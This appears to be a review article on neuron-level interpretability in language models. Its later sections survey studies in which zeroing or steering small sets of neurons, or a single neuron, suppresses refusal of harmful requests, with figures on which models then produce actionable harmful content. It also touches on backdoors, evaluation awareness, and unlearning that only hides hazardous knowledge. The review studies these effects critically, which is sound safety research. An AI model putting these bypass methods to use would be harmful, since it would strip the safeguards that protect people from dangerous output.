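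The steering result is probably possible because training gave many neurons write vectors that later layers respond to in useful ways. The number of available neurons can't explain it alone. If the 458,752 write vectors in Llama-3.1-8B pointed in random directions, the best match for any chosen direction would have a cosine of about 0.08 with it, so nearly all of a push along that neuron would be perpendicular to the chosen direction.

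A neuron that steers like a trained vector may not represent the same thing. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why using the Jacobian J, the matrix that converts a small push into a change in the token scores. Adding any vector u with Ju = 0 to a steering vector leaves its first-order effect unchanged. For example, suppose a push (x, y, z) changes a score by x + 2y. Then (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 7) both raise the score by 2, although they are at right angles to each other. Adding a vector that has very little effect on the output, rather than none, would leave the steering almost unchanged. Hewitt's vector, which had four effects at four strengths, is another reason to be cautious about inferring what a vector represents from how it steers.

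Neurons do have a practical advantage unrelated to steering strength. When a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on new data, each neuron in the new version still has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap compared these counterparts in models deliberately trained to have hidden faults. The faults included backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular input triggers, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour produces bad behaviour more widely. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

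They also applied it to models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

For several years, much of the field thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study because they are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. In the most famous example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

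The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and the directions can't all be at right angles. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) explains that this works if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three features:

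| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| River | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer computes its reading of each feature as the dot product of the two activations with that feature's row. If the text is only about a cat, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others. The layer recovers the right answer if it ignores negative readings. This scheme needs fewer neurons than features, but it makes errors when features occur together. With a cat and a car, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), so both features read 0.5 instead of 1. With all three features, the activations cancel and every reading is 0.

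In this example, raising the first neuron by 1 strengthens "cat" by 1 and weakens the other two by 0.5 each. Raising the second neuron by 1 does not change "cat", but strengthens "car" by 0.87 and weakens "river" by the same amount. An experimenter who tested only prompts about rivers and cars would see a clean switch and might call the second neuron a "car neuron". Clean steering is therefore compatible with superposition, and finding the side effects requires a wider set of prompts.

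Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, restate the case against reading neurons directly. They write that each neuron contributes to several features, which vary with context. Even with a perfect list of features, some pairs would have strong connections that are useless or harmful, because the features all interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two components that are never active together in ordinary text can still have a large weight between them.

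In ordinary use such a connection does nothing, because its two ends are never active at once. It could matter a great deal in forced pushes, since a push of 1.25 stream lengths on a prompt where the neuron is normally inactive could make the connection take effect. Some of the library's stranger personas might come from such connections, though no one has tested that.

### The case that neurons are already readable

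Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, however, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

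Cammarata explains the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it already detects. One neuron started by detecting "iy", then came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think they were unrelated.

Part of the argument rests on image models. Early interpretability research relied on InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition, a circuit found with Chris Olah in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to be stored across several neurons for dogs. No later neuron uses that combination.

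The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, a "Titanic" neuron activates most strongly for the ship, but more weakly for related topics such as other voyages and steam engines.

In another Goodfire study, Tigges and colleagues tested related claims in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, although some were polysemantic.

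Research agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and other models tried to use it:

- A judge with the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- Activations simulated from the description restored 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be restored. This applies to strong activations.
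- Agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison. If a description mentions only the island of Java but the neuron also fires on the programming language, the description would still score well, because random passages seldom mention either. Wu and colleagues' benchmark guards against this by including passages that use the same word in another sense. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it depends on how much the neuron fires as well as whether it fires.

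Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In their companion study, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on texts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds "John" in both cases.

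That neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds the reverse of its write vector. Pushing it up would add the write vector itself, which the neuron almost never does on its own. The Persona Library pushes every neuron both ways, so for neurons like this one, half of the results concern a direction that the model hardly uses.

### How many neurons each token needs

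In their best-known result, Tigges and colleagues dropped the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. They did not change a "shared expert" that runs on every token. If the loss starts at 2, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 and raises perplexity by about 6%.

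inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, asked whether this sparsity holds across models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose anyway, because the larger models have so many more:

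| Family | Smallest and largest model | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply also repeats the count on Goodfire's own model, this time including the shared expert. Goodfire's rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, so the model is still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

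In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the expert neurons' apparent selectivity comes from how the tokens are sorted. A router decides which experts process each token, so an expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

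The counts cast doubt on the idea that a short list of neurons can explain what a large model is doing on any given token. They don't directly contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a sentence could draw on 286,000 neurons that are each easy to describe. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

Average loss on ordinary text is also a poor guide to rare behaviours. Refusals make up a small part of most text, so a model could stop refusing with hardly any change in its average loss. In another LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts it tested, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are the cases where explaining neurons would be most useful for safety.

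### Readable neurons and powerful ones

Whether people can describe a neuron and whether it can change an answer are separate questions. A neuron might fire only on the *Titanic* and still contribute so little that removing it changes nothing. Goodfire's *Lion King* neurons were easy to name, but its demonstration removed 18 of them together. Conversely, Liu's neuron can force Llama to multiply, although nobody has established what it does in ordinary text.

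If Goodfire is right, pushing one neuron mostly adds one concept, so the direct effect should be easy to predict. That helps in choosing neurons to steer, as Shone and Dunlap did, but it gives no reason to expect the concept to be strong enough to override the rest of the model. If superposition is the better account, pushing one neuron adds a mixture of concepts, and more side effects are likely. A single neuron could still flip a behaviour if the mixture happened to include the right concept.

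The counts of neurons per token matter mainly for ablation. When a token's prediction draws on hundreds of thousands of neurons, removing one will usually do little. Exceptions occur because neurons contribute unequally and a narrow task may need far fewer of them. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of 100 for subject–verb agreement.

Both sides' findings suggest that one neuron should matter less in a larger model. In Cammarata's image models, a small network has a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. inneratom-ai finds more neurons at work on each token in larger models. This reasoning doesn't apply to steering, because in a model of any size a researcher can make the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream longer than the stream vector itself.

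Steering with several neurons at once can make up for the weak effect of each one. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) steered models on several tasks with sets of only 4 to 32 neurons spread across the layers. The method picked neurons only for their ability to produce the target behaviour, but sets for related tasks shared more neurons than sets for unrelated ones, which suggests that the choice reflects something about how the model works.

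Simple geometry shows why a small set of neurons can do what one neuron can't. Suppose each neuron's write vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction that changes the behaviour. Pushing one neuron until its write is half as long as the stream moves the stream 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 stream lengths in that direction. Now suppose 16 such neurons in the same layer have write vectors at right angles to one another, and each is pushed until its write is an eighth as long as the stream. Their combined write is also half as long as the stream, since √16 × 0.125 = 0.5, but it moves the stream 16 × 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.4 stream lengths in that direction. The shift is four times as large for the same total disturbance, and each neuron stays much closer to its ordinary range.

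## What small sets of neurons do to refusal

The first reports of neurons that control refusal involved thousands of neurons. By 2026, reports identified sets of a few hundred in some models, and researchers had begun to describe such a set as the mechanism behind refusal. The effects are large, but researchers choose neurons in different ways and find different ones. In most experiments, they also count refusals without checking what the model writes instead.

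### The first "safety neurons"

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after safety training. They took the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, trained each to hold conversations, and then trained it to prefer harmless replies. They scored each neuron by how much this safety training changed its activations while the model wrote replies.

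To test the top-scoring neurons, the researchers had the model without safety training write new replies. At every token, they also ran the safety-trained model on the same text and copied the chosen neurons' activations into the model writing the reply. This is activation patching, except that the activations come from another model instead of another prompt.

Copying about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of each model's total, reproduced most of the effect of safety training. On a scale where lower means safer, Llama 2's replies scored −2.4 without the copied neurons and −12.0 with them, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained model. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Copying the original set raised perplexity on ordinary text by at most 0.1.

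Chen and colleagues report a recovery of over 90%. But the safety scale has no natural zero, so a fairer measure is the share of the improvement that the patch restored. Calculated from their figures, that share is 102%, 97% and 81% for the three models on the main benchmark, and 81%, 82% and 71% on HarmBench, a harder benchmark.

The training method also meant that the effect could only be in the MLP neurons. It learned a scaling factor for each activation in the MLP blocks and left every weight unchanged, so copying all the neurons would have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. The informative result is that copying about one neuron in twenty is nearly enough to reproduce the effect. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also gives a figure of about 5%. Developers often retrain all the weights, and the result may not hold for models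 trained that way.

These neurons also affect helpfulness. When the researchers trained other copies of the models to be helpful, about 15,000 of the most affected neurons were the same. Copying those neurons' activations from the helpful Llama 2 into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but worsened its safety score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction improved safety by 12.9 and lowered helpfulness by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma showed the same trade-off. The top neurons' write vectors promote words related to food, conjunctions or closing brackets, not safety.

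Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, worked with finished chat models and removed units instead of adding them. Their "neuron" is a row or column of any weight matrix. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 77% of the ones they found were in attention blocks, so most were not MLP neurons at all. They looked for units whose removal changed a layer's output substantially on every harmful prompt in a set, then zeroed about 0.5% of each model's units:

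| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered, intact model | 4.2% | 19.0% | 36.7% |
| Same, random units zeroed | 6.0% | 21.9% | 38.6% |
| Same, selected units zeroed | 87.2% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Average accuracy on two ability tests, intact model | 36.5% | 70.6% | 51.4% |
| Same, random units zeroed | 35.6% | 68.4% | 51.5% |
| Same, selected units zeroed | 34.8% | 67.6% | 50.3% |

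The effect is far larger than that of random units, and accuracy falls only slightly. But Zhao and colleagues used keywords to judge whether a prompt was answered, so the table mainly shows that the stock refusals disappeared.

### Whether the same units turn up twice

If a set of units is the safety mechanism, different harmful prompts should lead to the same set. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds and found sets of neurons that overlapped by over 95%, but they used the same data each time.

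Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran the method of Zhao and colleagues on ten different sets of harmful prompts. They divided the number of units found in every run by the number found in at least one. This ratio would be 1 if every run found the same units. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across four chat models.

This is a strict measure. Suppose each of ten sets contains the same 100 units plus 10 that appear in no other set. Any two sets then overlap by 100 / 120, or 0.83, but all ten overlap by only 100 / 200, or 0.5. Scores of 0.48 to 0.62 are therefore compatible with a large stable core.

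A more serious problem appeared when Li and colleagues removed the units that the same method finds for ordinary, harmless instructions. The overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 across the four models, and in Llama 3 8B it fell from 0.58 to 0.19. Suppose the ten sets contained 100 different units in all, 58 of them in every set. Reaching 0.19 would require removing at least 48 of those 58, leaving 10 out of 52. So at least four-fifths of the units shared by all ten sets also matter for ordinary instructions, and the figures for the other three models lead to the same conclusion. The units that remain depend heavily on the prompts.

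Nine of the ten prompt sets came from one source. In Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues found that adding the tenth set last reduced the remaining overlap by 24%, compared with 3% when they added one more set from the common source. They present this as a problem with the consistency of the methods and do not dispute that changing the neurons changes behaviour. One explanation they suggest is that other neurons take over when the identified ones stop working.

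The findings on whether languages share safety neurons are also unsettled. Zhao and colleagues found that the safety units for any two of five languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. Both could be true if languages share a small set of units and each also has many of its own.

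### One neuron in a thousand

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) of Nous Research reported similar effects from much smaller sets. They ranked MLP neurons by the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, excluded neurons that are highly active on almost everything, and zeroed the top 0.1%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.1% is about 459 neurons, and in the 70-billion-parameter version it is about 2,300. As a share of the model, these sets are a few hundredths the size of those Chen and colleagues used.

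The researchers tested eight instruct models on JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. They also published a second set of results, for neurons chosen from fewer example prompts:

| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, 0.1% zeroed | Relative fall | Second results: intact | Second results: zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% | 34% | 62% | 43% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 47% | 44% | 58% | 26% |
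| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 34% | 62% | 89% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% | 18% | 79% | 73% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% | 12% | 87% | 97% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 58% | 36% | 93% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 2% | 98% | 83% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 8% | 90% | 66% | 5% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, and by more than half in six of them, although the paper's summary gives "over 50%" for all eight. Average accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, stayed within one point of the intact models'.

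The two sets of results disagree by more than chance would explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the neurons left 34% of refusals in one set and 5% in the other. Refusal rates also differed in the intact models. Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the requests in one set and 43% in the other. Herring and colleagues say the intact rates differ because they used fewer example prompts to choose the neurons, but that choice can't affect an unaltered model. Something else must have changed, such as the prompt format or the scoring. The effect has the same direction in both sets, but its exact size for any one model is uncertain.

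### What replaced the refusals

Herring and colleagues used keywords to detect refusals, which can miscount incoherent text as refusals. When they steered two of the Qwen models with a fitted direction at full strength, the models produced repetitive nonsense, and the keyword test classed 98% to 100% of it as refusals.

They also had a Llama model grade the replies with StrongREJECT, a rubric for how far a reply complies with a harmful request. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the score rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. They do not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but the gains are at most 0.06 and 0.31 either way, because the scale ends at 1.

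By the keyword measure, however, refusals fell by an average of 54 points in the Llama models and 67 points in the Qwen models. If every lost refusal had become a fully compliant reply, the rubric scores would have risen by about 0.54 and 0.67. Dividing the actual gains by these figures gives an average of at most 0.11 per lost refusal for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen. This assumes that both measures cover the same replies and other replies' scores did not change. Most of the lost Llama refusals seem to have become coherent replies with little actionable content, while the Qwen replies came closer to real compliance.

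Repetition was the only measure of writing quality. A reply scored 1 minus the share of its word sequences that were repeats, and the altered instruct models all scored above 0.96. These scores rule out the repetitive text that strong steering causes, but an off-topic reply or a refusal would also score well. MMLU is a better check, though it tests only short answers.

The paper presents neuron ablation as less damaging to the text than contrastive activation addition, which adds a fitted direction to the residual stream. At full strength, adding the direction drove MMLU accuracy close to zero. But "full strength" means different things for the two methods, because ablation can remove only what the neurons already contribute, while an added vector can be any length. At moderate strengths, the fitted direction reduced refusals about as much as ablation did.

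Strengthening the same neurons does damage the text. When the researchers doubled the activations, a Qwen model's reply degenerated into repetition. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience*, a web article about the work, lists the difference between amplification and ablation as an open question. Zeroing an activation and doubling it change the neuron's output by equal and opposite amounts, so the size of the initial change does not explain the difference. The effect of doubling may compound, because an amplified neuron can raise the activation of a selected neuron in a later layer, which the intervention then doubles. Zeroed neurons cannot build on one another in this way.

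### The missing controls

Herring and colleagues report no test on random neurons, whether or not matched for layer and activity. Earlier random controls make it unlikely that zeroing a random 0.1% of neurons would have the same effect. But ranking neurons by raw differences favours those with large activations, so a fair control would need equally active neurons. The steady MMLU scores are evidence against general damage, though they do not show how much of the fall in refusals is specific to these neurons.

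The published harmless example prompts are worded like the harmful ones but ask about things like baking a cake or changing a tire. Neurons whose activity differs between the two lists could therefore be responding to harmful intent, to crime as a subject, or to the coming refusal. Testing harmless questions about crime would help distinguish these possibilities.

The paper also claims that a "sparse circuit", containing less than a thousandth of the model's MLP neurons, makes up the refusal direction. Testing this would require the neurons' write vectors, which the ranking does not use. Each neuron's contribution is its activation difference multiplied by the dot product of its write vector with the refusal direction. The claim would hold if the selected neurons' contributions added up to most of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. Large activation differences do not ensure this.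 A neuron with a difference of 5 and a dot product of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while one with a difference of 1 and a dot product of 0.2 contributes 0.2 but ranks far lower.

Herring and colleagues do not report these sums or any other comparison with the direction. The neurons' positions also count against the claim. In the two small models with published layer counts, most of the selected neurons are near the end of the network. Joad and colleagues measured refusal directions around the middle of their models, where neurons near the end cannot yet have had any effect. The late neurons may respond to the direction and pass on its effect, but they can't create it there.

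### The same search in base models

Herring and colleagues ran the same search on the base version of each model and found neurons with similar differences in activation, but changing them only altered the content of the text. For example, the unmodified base Llama-3.2-1B repeated a question about picking a lock instead of answering it. Zeroing the neurons made it write that lock picking is a skill people can learn. Amplifying them made it begin to recommend a method, whereas amplification made the instruct model refuse more firmly. The researchers conclude that later training turns an existing structure into a "gate" for refusal.

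The refusal counts are weak evidence for this, because five of the eight base models refused less than 13% of the requests before any change, which left few refusals to remove. Refusals did fall in the models that refused more often. Qwen2.5-72B went from 35% to 21%, a relative fall of 40%, compared with 36% for the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused more often on average, so there would have been more refusals to remove.

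The neurons also mostly differ between the two versions. The two top-200 sets shared 17 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 28 in Qwen2.5-3B. Chance alone would give fewer than one shared neuron, so training keeps some of the original set but replaces at least 86% of it.

The top neurons are concentrated in the last layers both before and after training, but this is not specific to refusal. In the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the top 200 neurons for refusal were in the last three layers, compared with 86.5% for naming capitals and 82.5% for subject–verb agreement. Activations may differ more in late layers whatever the task.

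Chen and colleagues also tested the idea more directly, by copying the 20,000 neurons' activations from the safety-trained Llama 2 into the base model. The base model's safety score improved from 2.2 to −7.2, so the rest of the model could already turn suitable activations into safer replies. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' finding that base and chat models represent harmful prompts along much the same direction. Later training seems to change which neurons supply the signal, and how strongly, more than it changes how the model responds to it.

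### Neurons selected for something else

A November 2026 study shows how easily a set of neurons chosen for another reason can affect refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* looked for neurons behind remarks such as "this may be a test" in the written reasoning of QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. The researchers compared activations in sentences containing such remarks with those in the rest of the reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 sentences mentioned refusing.

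They then held the selected neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning. The remarks about testing nearly disappeared, as described earlier, but the model also refused less often. There are several possible reasons:

- The model bases its answer on its written reasoning, which no longer mentions a test.
- The model may recognize tests less well internally, whether or not it writes about them.
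- The neurons may themselves write along the refusal direction.

To check the first explanation, the researchers looked at about 400 questions per run on which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Replacing the activations of 30,000 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%. Replacing those of random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 54.5%. The larger drop could not have come from removing mentions of a test, because the model made none on these questions even without the intervention.

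To isolate the neurons' direct writes, they used a projection. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to an MLP block's output, and let r be that layer's refusal direction, with length 1. They replaced Δ with

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

which removes the part of the change that lies along r. If r = (1, 0, 0) and Δ = (−2, 3, 1), then Δ′ = (0, 3, 1). The block writes as much along the refusal direction as it would have without the intervention, but the rest of the change goes through.

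With the projection, the remarks about testing stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals returned. Comparing the two versions of the intervention on 440 questions gave these estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Neurons replaced | Change in refusal rate | Share due to missing remarks | Share due to writes along the refusal direction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 51% (0 to 97) | 39% (−7 to 87) |
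| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 57% (35 to 83) | 39% (16 to 62) |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 48% (31 to 64) | 47% (32 to 63) |

The remainder could come from weaker internal recognition of tests, from other directions that affect refusal, or from how later layers respond to the rest of the change. The projection protects only one direction in each block's output, so it does not block any of these.

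This study also measured the angle between the neurons' write vectors and the refusal direction, which Herring and colleagues did not. On average, the selected neurons were barely more aligned with the refusal direction than random ones, with mean absolute cosines of 0.013 and 0.012. But 111 of the 30,000 selected neurons were among the 0.1% in their layer most closely aligned with it, compared with about 28 expected from random selection. Some of these 111 pointed along the refusal direction and some against it.

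The effects on refusal are small compared with those in the instruct models. Still, a researcher who measured only refusal might have called these "refusal neurons", even though the search that found them had almost nothing to do with refusing. Changing the number of neurons replaced can also partly separate the effect on refusal from the effect on remarks about testing. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, replacing just 1,000 neurons greatly reduced those remarks while refusal stayed close to its usual level.

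### Several directions, several sets

Anyone searching for the neurons behind refusal assumes that there is one thing to find. Joad and colleagues studied 11 kinds of refusal, and their results suggest a common core with many additions. In one test, they removed a single direction from each of three models and counted how many harmful requests the models stopped refusing. Removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal often worked poorly on the full mixture, stopping 0% to 14% of the refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively.

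They found the same structure with sparse autoencoders. Some features were active in all the kinds of refusal, and more were active in only one or a few. The more specific features seem to affect how a model refuses. Steering along one direction made a model stress that it is not human, while steering along others produced legal disclaimers or short statements of confusion. A set of neurons chosen with one type of harmful prompt may therefore include part of the shared core along with neurons for a particular style of refusal. Zeroing that set could remove the phrases that a keyword test detects and leave other kinds of refusal in place.

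The sets found so far also differ in location. Zhao and colleagues found theirs mostly in attention blocks in the earlier part of the network, while Herring and colleagues found theirs in MLP blocks and, in the models where layer counts are given, near the end. Each group saw refusals fall sharply after zeroing its own set. These findings are compatible if early components detect a harmful request and later ones turn that signal into a refusal, since disrupting either step would stop the refusal.

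Redundant sets would behave differently. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and has two sets of neurons involved in refusal:

| Neurons zeroed | Refusals if both sets are needed | Refusals if either set is enough |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 5% | 90% |
| Second set | 5% | 90% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

Real models may combine the two arrangements. The large effects of single sets suggest a chain, but most of the models kept some refusals after the intervention, and those refusals must have had another source. Eswar and colleagues also found that largely different sets of rows can each add refusals, which suggests alternatives. Zeroing two of the published sets separately and then together in one model would help to distinguish the arrangements, but none of these studies reports doing so.

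Even a complete account of refusal in one model might not apply to another, because training affects how concentrated refusal is in a few neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly finds the neurons that best separate harmful from harmless prompts and suppresses them, so that the model has to spread the signal over others. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different training method by ablating safety neurons before and after training. In the original Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 88% of the time after ablation, which lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 13%. In the retrained model, they succeeded 78% of the time, and accuracy fell by nearly 25%. Refusal still depended on safety neurons after retraining, but ablating them was less effective and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

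## Whether one neuron can control refusal

Zeroing a few hundred neurons can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reported that intervening on one neuron suppressed refusal in seven open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A model that stops refusing may give the user what they asked for, but it may instead write a fluent lecture about the request or change only its opening words. Liu measured how often each outcome occurs.

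### Six neurons and three judges

Liu audited six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B: the one that Kazemi and colleagues had published and five new ones. Liu steered each neuron on the same 24 harmful requests and scored the replies in three ways, from the most lenient to the strictest:

- **Opening words.** The reply passes if it does not begin with a stock refusal phrase. This test misses refusals that come after a friendly opening.
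- **Coherent non-refusal.** Claude Haiku reads the whole reply and checks that it is coherent and never refuses.
- **Actionable content.** A stricter model judge checks that the reply is coherent, stays on the request, complies with it and gives specific details that would advance it. Moralizing, general discussion and freely available information do not count.

The published neuron and one of the new ones (A and B) each produced actionable content on 21 of the 24 requests, or 88%. The other four did worse:

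| Neuron | Coherent non-refusal | 95% interval | Actionable content | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 23 of 24 (96%) | 80–99% | 18 of 24 (75%) | 55–88% |
| D | 15 of 24 (62%) | 43–79% | 4 of 24 (17%) | 7–36% |
| E | 15 of 24 (62%) | 43–79% | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |
| F | 7 of 24 (29%) | 15–49% | 0 of 24 | 0–14% |

These are Wilson intervals. If p is the observed rate on n requests, the interval contains every true rate r for which

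|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

When p is 0 and n is 24, this gives r ≤ 3.84 / 27.84, or about 0.14. So even for neuron E, the true rate of actionable content could be as high as about one reply in seven.

The table shows that counting non-refusals can greatly overstate how much usable content a model gives. But Liu's conclusion that coherent non-refusal does not predict actionable content is too strong for the four Llama neurons in the table. Neuron C has the highest rate on both measures, and neuron F is last or joint last on both. Neurons D and E have the same non-refusal rate but differ by four replies in actionable content, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11 on Fisher's exact test).

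The Qwen models are better evidence for Liu's conclusion. One Qwen neuron passed the opening-words test on nearly 100% of requests but scored zero on both stricter tests. The Qwen2.5-3B neuron described earlier produced 20 coherent non-refusals out of 24, but none contained actionable content.

Liu summarizes each model's weakness with two numbers, both taken from whichever audited neuron scored highest. One is the width of the window between the trigger and the collapse ceiling, and the other is the rate of actionable content:

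| Model | Widest window | Highest rate of actionable content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.50 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.44 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 0% |

In Gemma, normalization kept single neurons from reaching the usual trigger for refusal. The zeros for Qwen are harder to interpret. Both numbers can only rise as Liu audits more neurons, so a wider search might find one that produces actionable content. Llama is also the largest of the five models, and the smaller ones may know too little to give a specific answer even when they don't refuse. Testing a version of each Qwen model trained to comply with every request would show how much actionable content the model can produce.

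### How far to trust the scores

Simple refusal detectors can miss "can't" when the model writes it with a curly apostrophe, or count endless repetition as compliance. Model judges make other errors. Liu found that an ordinary chat model refused the labeling task and so did not label replies as harmful, while a purpose-built safety classifier flagged broken text as unsafe. An early judge with only two categories found actionable content in the replies produced by steering another Llama neuron, but the stricter judge found none.

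Some scoring rules also give partial credit to empty replies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula for StrongREJECT, the rubric that Herring and colleagues used:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is rated 0 or 1, and the other two ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A persuasive reply with no specifics can therefore score 0.5, the same as a reply halfway up both scales. Liu's strict judge would give the persuasive reply no credit.

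A model can stop refusing harmful requests and still not help with them. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, the unmodified Gemma model refused every harmful prompt. After one of the ablations, 75% of the replies were still refusals, 15% were deflections and 10% were neither. The model often switched to remarks such as "This is a dangerous request" and still withheld the harmful content.

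Other researchers check their judges more thoroughly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) scored every reply with two judges from different model families, and the judges agreed less often when the replies were less fluent. This is a concern for steering, which often makes text less fluent. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, the judge refused to score 34 of 800 replies, so a native speaker labelled them by hand. Liu does not report how often the strict judge agrees with human readers.

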